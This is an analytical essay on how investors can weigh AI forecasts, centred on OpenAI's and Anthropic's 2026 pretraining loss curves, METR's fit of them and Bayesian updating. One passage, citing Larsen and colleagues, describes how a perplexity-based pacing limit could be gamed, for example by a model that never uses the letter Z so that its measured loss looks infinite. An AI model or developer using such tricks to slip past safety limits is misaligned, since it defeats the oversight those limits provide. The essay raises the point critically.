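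Marcus also predicted that no single AI system would solve more than four of ten hard tasks by the end of 2025. He had agreed on the tasks with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, and *2025 in AI predictions* marks the forecast as correct. Marcus had been wrong about GPT-4, so investors had reason not to track his every prediction, but ignoring him after 2022 would have meant missing an accurate one.

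In November 2024, The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that leading laboratories were getting disappointing results from larger models. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found the gains small for the price, so the reports were probably right about that model. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was also cautious, saying in December 2024 that progress would get harder in 2025 because "the low-hanging fruit is gone".

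Many readers concluded that AI progress as a whole had stalled, which was too broad. Laboratories were already getting large gains from reinforcement learning and from letting models compute for longer before answering, and time horizons grew faster after 2024 than before. Even for pretraining, OpenAI's published losses fell much faster in 2026 than in the preceding years. The narrower claim that adding compute to an unchanged recipe brings modest gains still holds, and the 2020 scaling law implied the same thing.

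### What larger studies found

Measuring how often a type of forecast comes true requires many examples. For company projections, the best evidence comes from SPACs, listed shell companies that take a private business public by merging with it. *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections* examined mergers from 2004 through 2021, in which 80% of the businesses gave investors projections, for four years ahead on average. Of the businesses whose actual revenue was already known, only 35% had met or beaten their projections.

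The success rate fell as the projections reached further ahead. In a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2022), the researchers explain that they could not yet check many of the long projections because most of the mergers were recent. The final rate may therefore be even lower. Most of these businesses were not AI laboratories, but they had similar reasons to impress investors and similarly short histories. For a young AI company's revenue forecast several years ahead, 35% is a more sensible starting point than Anthropic's success in 2026, which people know about partly because Anthropic did so well.

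Forecasts of AI test scores, by contrast, have tended to be too low. In 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt ran a contest to predict how well the best model would do on MATH, a set of competition problems, by June 2022. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that the forecasters expected 12.7%, and that many considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely. The best model scored 50.3%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that by the second year machine-learning researchers had become better at judging their own uncertainty, but the forecasts of superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, were still too low.

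A larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants and 172 questions, 38 of which now have answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to what AI went on to do.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| The score it reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score it reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
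| The score it reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The 2.3% forecast for the Olympiad has a Brier score of about 0.95, almost the worst possible. But all four surprises came from the rapid improvement of language models, so they are more like one large mistake than four separate ones.

The participants were too optimistic about the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. They expected it to be $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it was $7.50. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. That supports using a trend line as the first guess for a benchmark score a year or two ahead, but not extending one for a decade. Forecasters' accuracy on these short-term questions was almost unrelated to their views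 on dangers up to 2100.

Other collections also contain forecasts that were too bold. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very rapid progress. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, a change expected after 12 months would take about 18. *2025 in AI predictions* rated ten of 12 forecasts about 2025 false or mostly false, and nine of those ten had overestimated AI.

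The difference is probably due mainly to who chose the questions. Contest organisers ask everyone about the same tests, including people who expect little. People who volunteer forecasts on social media tend to expect something dramatic, as the list's compiler acknowledges. The subject also matters, because the contests mostly asked about test scores, while several of the bold forecasts concerned jobs or systems that could match people at everything. Investors should therefore be careful about inferring that experts are underestimating profits because they underestimated benchmark scores.

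The State of AI Report, an annual survey of the field, has a longer record. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next 12 months, which its writers grade a year later without changing the wording. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. Counting only full hits, the success rate is 48%, with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. Because the writers grade their own predictions, the "partly right" verdicts deserve some suspicion.

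They found that they had been wrong about timing more often than direction. In 2023, for example, they predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year, but this happened later. With half credit for partial hits, their predictions made up to 2024 scored 75% on what companies would build and sell but only 38% on investment. There were just four investment predictions, so the difference could easily be luck.

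### How far a hand-picked list can go

The table sorts the individual forecasts by outcome and error. A revenue forecast counts as a hit if the company met or beat it, the same test as in the SPAC study.

| Forecast or claim | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023: a model ten times as capable | Can't be scored | No agreed scale |
| Anthropic, 2023: leaders of 2025 and 2026 can't be caught | Open | |
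| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code within six months | Miss | Timing at Anthropic, scope elsewhere |
| Anthropic, 2025: up to $26 billion in 2026 | Hit | Too low |
| OpenAI, 2025: very small discoveries in 2026 | Hit | Too cautious |
| Schrittwieser, 2025: a full day's work by mid-2026 | Hit | |
| Musk, 2024: smarter than any human in 2025 | Miss | Timing, at best |
| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Miss | Direction |
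| Marcus, 2025: no more than four of ten tasks | Hit | |
| Common reading of the late-2024 reports: AI progress has stalled | Miss | Scope |

Four of the eight claims with a verdict were hits. Even if the eight were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 16% to 84%, so they are too few to give a useful base rate. The sample is also far from random, because people remember forecasts that were bold, famous or embarrassing. Suppose half of all forecasts come true, but journalists cover 20% of the misses and 10% of the hits. Out of 100 forecasts, readers would hear about ten misses and five hits, and would think that only a third come true.

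To build a proper sample from documents instead of memory, researchers could collect every dated, measurable forecast in the official posts, filings and investor calls of a fixed group of companies from 2022 to 2025, including companies that later failed. Two graders who didn't know who had made each forecast would separately judge whether it came true, using criteria written in advance. The researchers would report the share of correct forecasts separately for revenue, products and benchmark scores, and compare each share with how often simply extending the trend would have been correct. With 200 independent forecasts in a category, the margin of error for that category's share would be about seven percentage points.

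Independent forecasts are hard to get, because one delayed model can make ten forecasts fail together. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026), an audit of the evidence behind AI forecasts, found that many results came from a small number of sources and that new versions of a benchmark did not always keep the same scale. A grader therefore has to specify the version of the test as well as the score. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes regular forecasting contests on events six to 24 months away, which would build a record that doesn't depend on what executives choose to predict.

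Pitch decks are the hardest documents to sample because the public sees only the ones that leak. An investment fund that has kept the decks it received in 2022 and 2023, including those from companies it turned down, could check their forecasts against what happened. This would give the fund a better base rate for its next decision than anyone can build from public statements.

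## A worked case using the loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

OpenAI's loss chart of November 22, 2026 is a good test case for using all of these checks together because it came with numbers, outsiders critiqued it in detail within days, and Anthropic responded with its own curve on December 4. The claim to evaluate is that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, began to improve faster in 2026.

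### What OpenAI measured

The chart gives the log-perplexity, or loss, of 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured each as a base model, meaning before reinforcement learning, on a fixed set of code from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary by overfeed.news, lists the main values as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that "started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics". Those losses correspond to typical probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the right token. The losses are far below those in the 2020 scaling paper, partly because code is more predictable than prose.

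Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from the simple process of training a program to compress a very large body of data. Compressing text is equivalent to predicting it, because a good compressor gives the shortest codes to the most likely tokens. An ideal compressor uses −log₂(p) bits for a token with probability p, so a loss of 0.91 equals 1.31 bits per token and a loss of 0.76 equals 1.10. A million tokens of OpenAI's code would therefore compress to about 164 kilobytes with GPT-4's predictions and 137 kilobytes with the later model's.

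Pachocki wants AI developers to agree on limits based partly on this number. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four weaknesses of the measure that Pachocki names: losses are hard to compare between laboratories, they are far removed from the tests a developer could act on, they don't reflect progress made outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low they can go.

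In his post, he also expects further "transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70, and thinks another burst of pretraining advances could "conceivably" come as soon as 2027. Both forecasts are hard to check because he doesn't define "transformative" and almost no outcome could prove the second wrong. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI matched abilities to losses after it had seen both, so an investor can't use the chart to predict what a model with a loss of 0.69 will be able to do.

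### METR's two straight lines

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to OpenAI's points. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left out the last point, an unreleased internal model. Leaving it out kept the dates comparable, because that model has only an evaluation date and the others have release dates.

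The bend is much more certain than the figure of seven. The earlier slope is so close to zero that a small change in it changes the ratio a lot. If the later slope stays at 0.156, an earlier slope of 0.039 gives a ratio of four and one of 0.016 gives a ratio of ten. METR now puts the speed-up at roughly four to ten times, depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The absolute change is less sensitive to the earlier slope. Over nine months, the old rate would have lowered the loss by about 0.02, and the new one lowered it by about 0.12.

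A straight line also fits the earlier years poorly. GPT-4 came out within about a year of GPT-3.5 and had a loss 0.08 lower, a drop that would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. Then progress nearly stopped. Mowshowitz's review of the release, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), points out that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, released nearly three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3.

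The one exception was GPT-4.5, the larger model that disappointed many users in February 2025, which had about the same loss as GPT-5.5. Some of the fall in 2026 therefore took OpenAI back to a level it had already reached. If the chart showed only the lowest loss to date, it would have a step down in early 2025 and a gentler bend in 2026.

### Why the loss might have fallen faster

In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), an anonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, thinks the bend mostly shows OpenAI catching up. gw recalls that OpenAI was widely known to have failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its problems, applied two years of ordinary improvements in one go, and then trained several larger models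 in quick succession on chips it already had. This timing is possible, because gw puts five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2, and outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months.

gw doesn't claim that this is definitely right, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat" and thinks METR was wrong to leave it out. It makes a large difference to a forecast. A company can apply a backlog of research only once, so the loss should fall more slowly after OpenAI has used it up.

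Better training text could also explain some of the fall. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Newer text reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The largest of these models used only 10^19 operations, and the study stops before 2026, so it can't explain OpenAI's bend. But it shows that a laboratory can make large gains in pretraining without buying more chips.

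OpenAI could settle much of this by publishing more data. METR's post discusses what further data would help, and Raschka would like to see the same chart with training operations on the horizontal axis. The table lists the data that would test each explanation.

| Explanation | Data that would test it | What it would mean for the next few years |
|---|---|---|
| More training compute | Operations used for each model | Progress continues while the company can keep buying more |
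| Better methods or text | Small models trained with the old and new recipes on equal compute | Progress depends on new ideas, which are harder to schedule |
| Catching up after failed runs | Losses of the runs from 2023 to 2025 that OpenAI never released | Progress slows once the backlog is gone |
| A fault in the measurement | Losses on several new collections of text | The bend tells investors nothing about progress |

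Only the explanation in the first row directly supports spending more on data centres. The explanations can be true together, since a company that had fixed its training methods would have good reason to train larger models straight away.

### Whether the measurement could have caused the bend

Toby Ord, whose reading of the 2020 curves appeared in the Forethought essay, worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph came from how the company measured loss. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. A small test set makes each model's measured loss less certain. But all 13 models predicted the same code, so a passage unusually hard for one was probably hard for the others too, and much of the error cancels when readers compare their losses.

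A change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, could distort the chart more. OpenAI switched to a new one with GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase raises the concern that the chart doesn't correct for it. Suppose the new tokenizer divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. A model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 did would have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would be about 0.96 instead of 0.91. A model whose total loss was 5% lower would still have a loss per token of 0.91, so the chart would show no improvement.

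This kind of error would make the years before 2026 look flatter than they were and exaggerate the bend. It couldn't produce the fall in 2026 itself, unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again that year to one with shorter tokens. Reporting the loss per byte of code would remove the problem.

I would worry more about the test text if the chart mixed several sets, but code from one company is still a narrow sample.

 

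Raschka expects some future gains in pretraining to come from working out how much code to include in the training text. If OpenAI trained its 2026 models on more code, their loss on code would fall faster than their loss on other text. If the test set includes code written by OpenAI's recent models, later models trained on similar code would also have unusually low loss on it. Patel and Han avoided this problem by comparing their models on ten benchmarks, because loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever training text most resembled it.

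A measure becomes less reliable when someone has a reason to manipulate it. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing a Z, so its measured loss is infinite, and it would satisfy any limit of the kind Pachocki proposes. A company facing such a limit would want its loss to look high, while one raising money would want it to look low. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set for all the leading laboratories, but they would also want auditors to look for tricks.

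### Why the unknown floor matters

From GPT-4 to the model that made the mathematical breakthroughs, the loss fell by 0.15, or 16% of the total. How much of the possible improvement this represents depends on the lowest loss a model could reach, which OpenAI doesn't know.

| Assumed floor | Reducible loss at 0.91 | Reducible loss at 0.76 | Fall | Time from 0.76 to the floor at 0.156 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
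| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.26 | 37% | 20 months |
| 0.6 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 48% | 12 months |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 71% | 5 months |

If the floor is 0.5, OpenAI has removed a little over a third of GPT-4's reducible loss and has plenty of room to improve, but if the floor is 0.7, it has removed nearly three-quarters and has almost no room left. Pachocki expects models to reach 0.68 to 0.70, so he must think the floor is lower than that, but he may be wrong.

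The last column shows why nobody should extend METR's second line very far. A straight line would hit the floor within two years in every row, whereas a real loss curve flattens as it approaches the floor. The finding that progress sped up still holds. As the loss gets closer to any floor, the same absolute fall removes a larger share of the loss remaining above it, so measured by that share, the speed-up was even greater than METR's ratio.

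Outsiders can't estimate the floor from OpenAI's chart, because it has dates where the compute should be.

### What Anthropic's curve adds

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling paper and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve twelve days after OpenAI published its own. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss "an excellent research tool" for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One drawback is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Large-scale reinforcement learning had greatly raised scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that METR used at Anthropic, while barely changing the loss.

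Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. On Epoch AI's index, o3 scores about 147, and the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 points a year before. At the faster rate, a 22-point gap is more than a year and a half of progress, and a chart of pretraining loss would not show it.

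METR found that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's. According to Techkoll, METR thinks part of the difference may come from earlier years, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling. The companies used different test text, so readers can compare the shapes of the two curves but not their levels. The shapes give some support to gw's account that OpenAI was catching up. In that case, OpenAI's curve should bend more than Anthropic's, whereas a discovery that both laboratories used should bend both curves sharply.

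The capability scores are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's chart. The loss curve bends in early 2026, but neither Epoch AI's index nor METR's, whose method Kinniment and colleagues describe, has a matching bend. In a December 5 research note, three METR researchers suggested that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as the working text they write before answering. If OpenAI's models improved mainly in that way before 2026 and mainly in pretraining afterwards, benchmark scores could rise steadily while the loss first stalled and then dropped. METR presents this as a possible explanation, and it reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

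An earlier result from Epoch AI fits this idea. It tested four measures of ability for an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models and found none in the measure based on WeirdML V2. That test allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, so the model has less opportunity to benefit from extra output. Epoch AI itself suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on such restricted conditions.

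If METR's explanation is right, the loss really did fall faster, but OpenAI's models as a whole were not improving seven times faster, because one source of progress had replaced another.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a reader's confidence. It is simplest with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

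odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. If an investor starts at even odds, or 50%, a chart with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%.

Now suppose the company would probably have shown a chart like this whether or not the claim was true, because it could have picked another test, starting date or model. The chance of its showing one was 90% if the claim was true and 80% if it was false. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, so the investor's confidence should rise only from 50% to 53%. The company's freedom to choose removes nearly all of the chart's value as evidence, even if the chart looks as impressive as the first one.

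A separate test can restore that value. If an outside group then measures the models on its own text and gets a result nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the odds become 1.125 × 9, or about 10 to 1, which is a probability of 91%. Nearly all of the investor's confidence would then come from the outside test.

Multiplying the ratios like this is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that once a reader knows whether the claim is true, the first result doesn't help predict the second. Suppose each of two checks has a 90% chance of supporting a true claim and a 30% chance of supporting a false one. A supporting result from either check has a likelihood ratio of 3. If the checks are independent and both support the claim, their combined ratio is 9, which raises an investor's confidence in the claim from 50% to 90%.

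Suppose instead that both checks use the same test text. If the claim is false and the first check supported it anyway, the text is probably at fault, and the second check might then have an 80% chance of making the same mistake. The second check's likelihood ratio falls from 0.9/0.3, or 3, to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125. The combined ratio is 3 × 1.125, or about 3.4, so the second check raises the investor's confidence only from 75% to 77%.

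Most of the commentary on OpenAI's chart, including METR's calculation, Raschka's post and Mowshowitz's review, uses the same 13 losses that OpenAI published. These analyses can expose mistakes in how people read the figures, but if the test code is unrepresentative, they will all be misleading in the same way. Anthropic's curve counts for more because it comes from different models and text. The lack of a bend in METR's and Epoch AI's indices should count as somewhat less than two results against the claim, since both indices score many of the same models.

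METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast may not bear on pretraining. In a late-2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist notes that OpenAI and Anthropic each sped up once on Epoch AI's index, by a factor of about two, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. He asks why Anthropic's speed-up shouldn't simply be the effect of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving later than it did at OpenAI. If so, an investor who counted the speed-up as confirmation of OpenAI's loss chart would be mixing evidence about reinforcement learning with evidence about pretraining.

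### Putting the chart through every check

OpenAI measured the bend in its loss curve internally, and Pachocki's statements about 2027 are forecasts. The vertical axis has numbers and the test text is fixed, but the horizontal axis shows dates, and outsiders don't have the error bars needed to judge the fit. Loss only loosely predicts ability, as GPT-4o and o3 show. OpenAI chose the test and when to publish. However, it included nearly three years with little improvement, which a company that wanted only to impress investors would have left out, and it gave rivals useful information.

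Because the chart is a post on a private company's website, an investor who sued over it would have to prove intent or recklessness. No referee has asked OpenAI how it collected the code or whether it measured other text. Independent groups have refitted the numbers, but none has measured the models. OpenAI has a good record of predicting loss, with a very accurate forecast for GPT-4, but the industry's record on broad predictions a year or more ahead is mixed.

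The claim must be precise before anyone can assign it a probability. A reasonable version is that OpenAI's pretraining improved at least twice as fast in 2026 as on average from 2023 through 2025, on text in general, not only on OpenAI's code. The calculation starts from even odds, and the ratios in the table are judgments.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's chart, including the flat years | 4 | 80% |
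| The weaker bend in Anthropic's curve | 1.5 | 86% |
| No bend in the two capability indices | 0.7 | 81% |

The first ratio affects the result most. A reader who distrusts the test code might set it at 2 and end up at 68%, while one who trusts OpenAI's measurements might set it at 8 and end up at 89%. The claim is probably true at any of these figures. OpenAI's loss on its own code almost certainly fell faster in 2026, because otherwise the company published false numbers.

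The chance that the loss will keep falling by 0.156 a year through 2027 is much lower, perhaps one in three. OpenAI may have used up its backlog of research, and the curve has to flatten as it nears the floor, although AI's growing share of the research could offset both. The chart gives almost no evidence that another $100 billion of compute would produce a similar fall, which is the claim investors most need to judge.

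These estimates would change most if an outsider measured the loss per byte of OpenAI's old and new base models on several kinds of unpublished text. If the test found a clear acceleration, and that result was nine times as likely if the claim was true as if it was false, 81% would rise to 97%. Equally strong evidence against the claim would lower it to 32%. To assess the investment case, investors would need OpenAI to publish the number of operations used to train each of the 13 models. If the loss fell in 2026 mainly where compute rose, the chart would be evidence for building more data centres, but if it fell at constant compute, the improvement would be due to the researchers' work.
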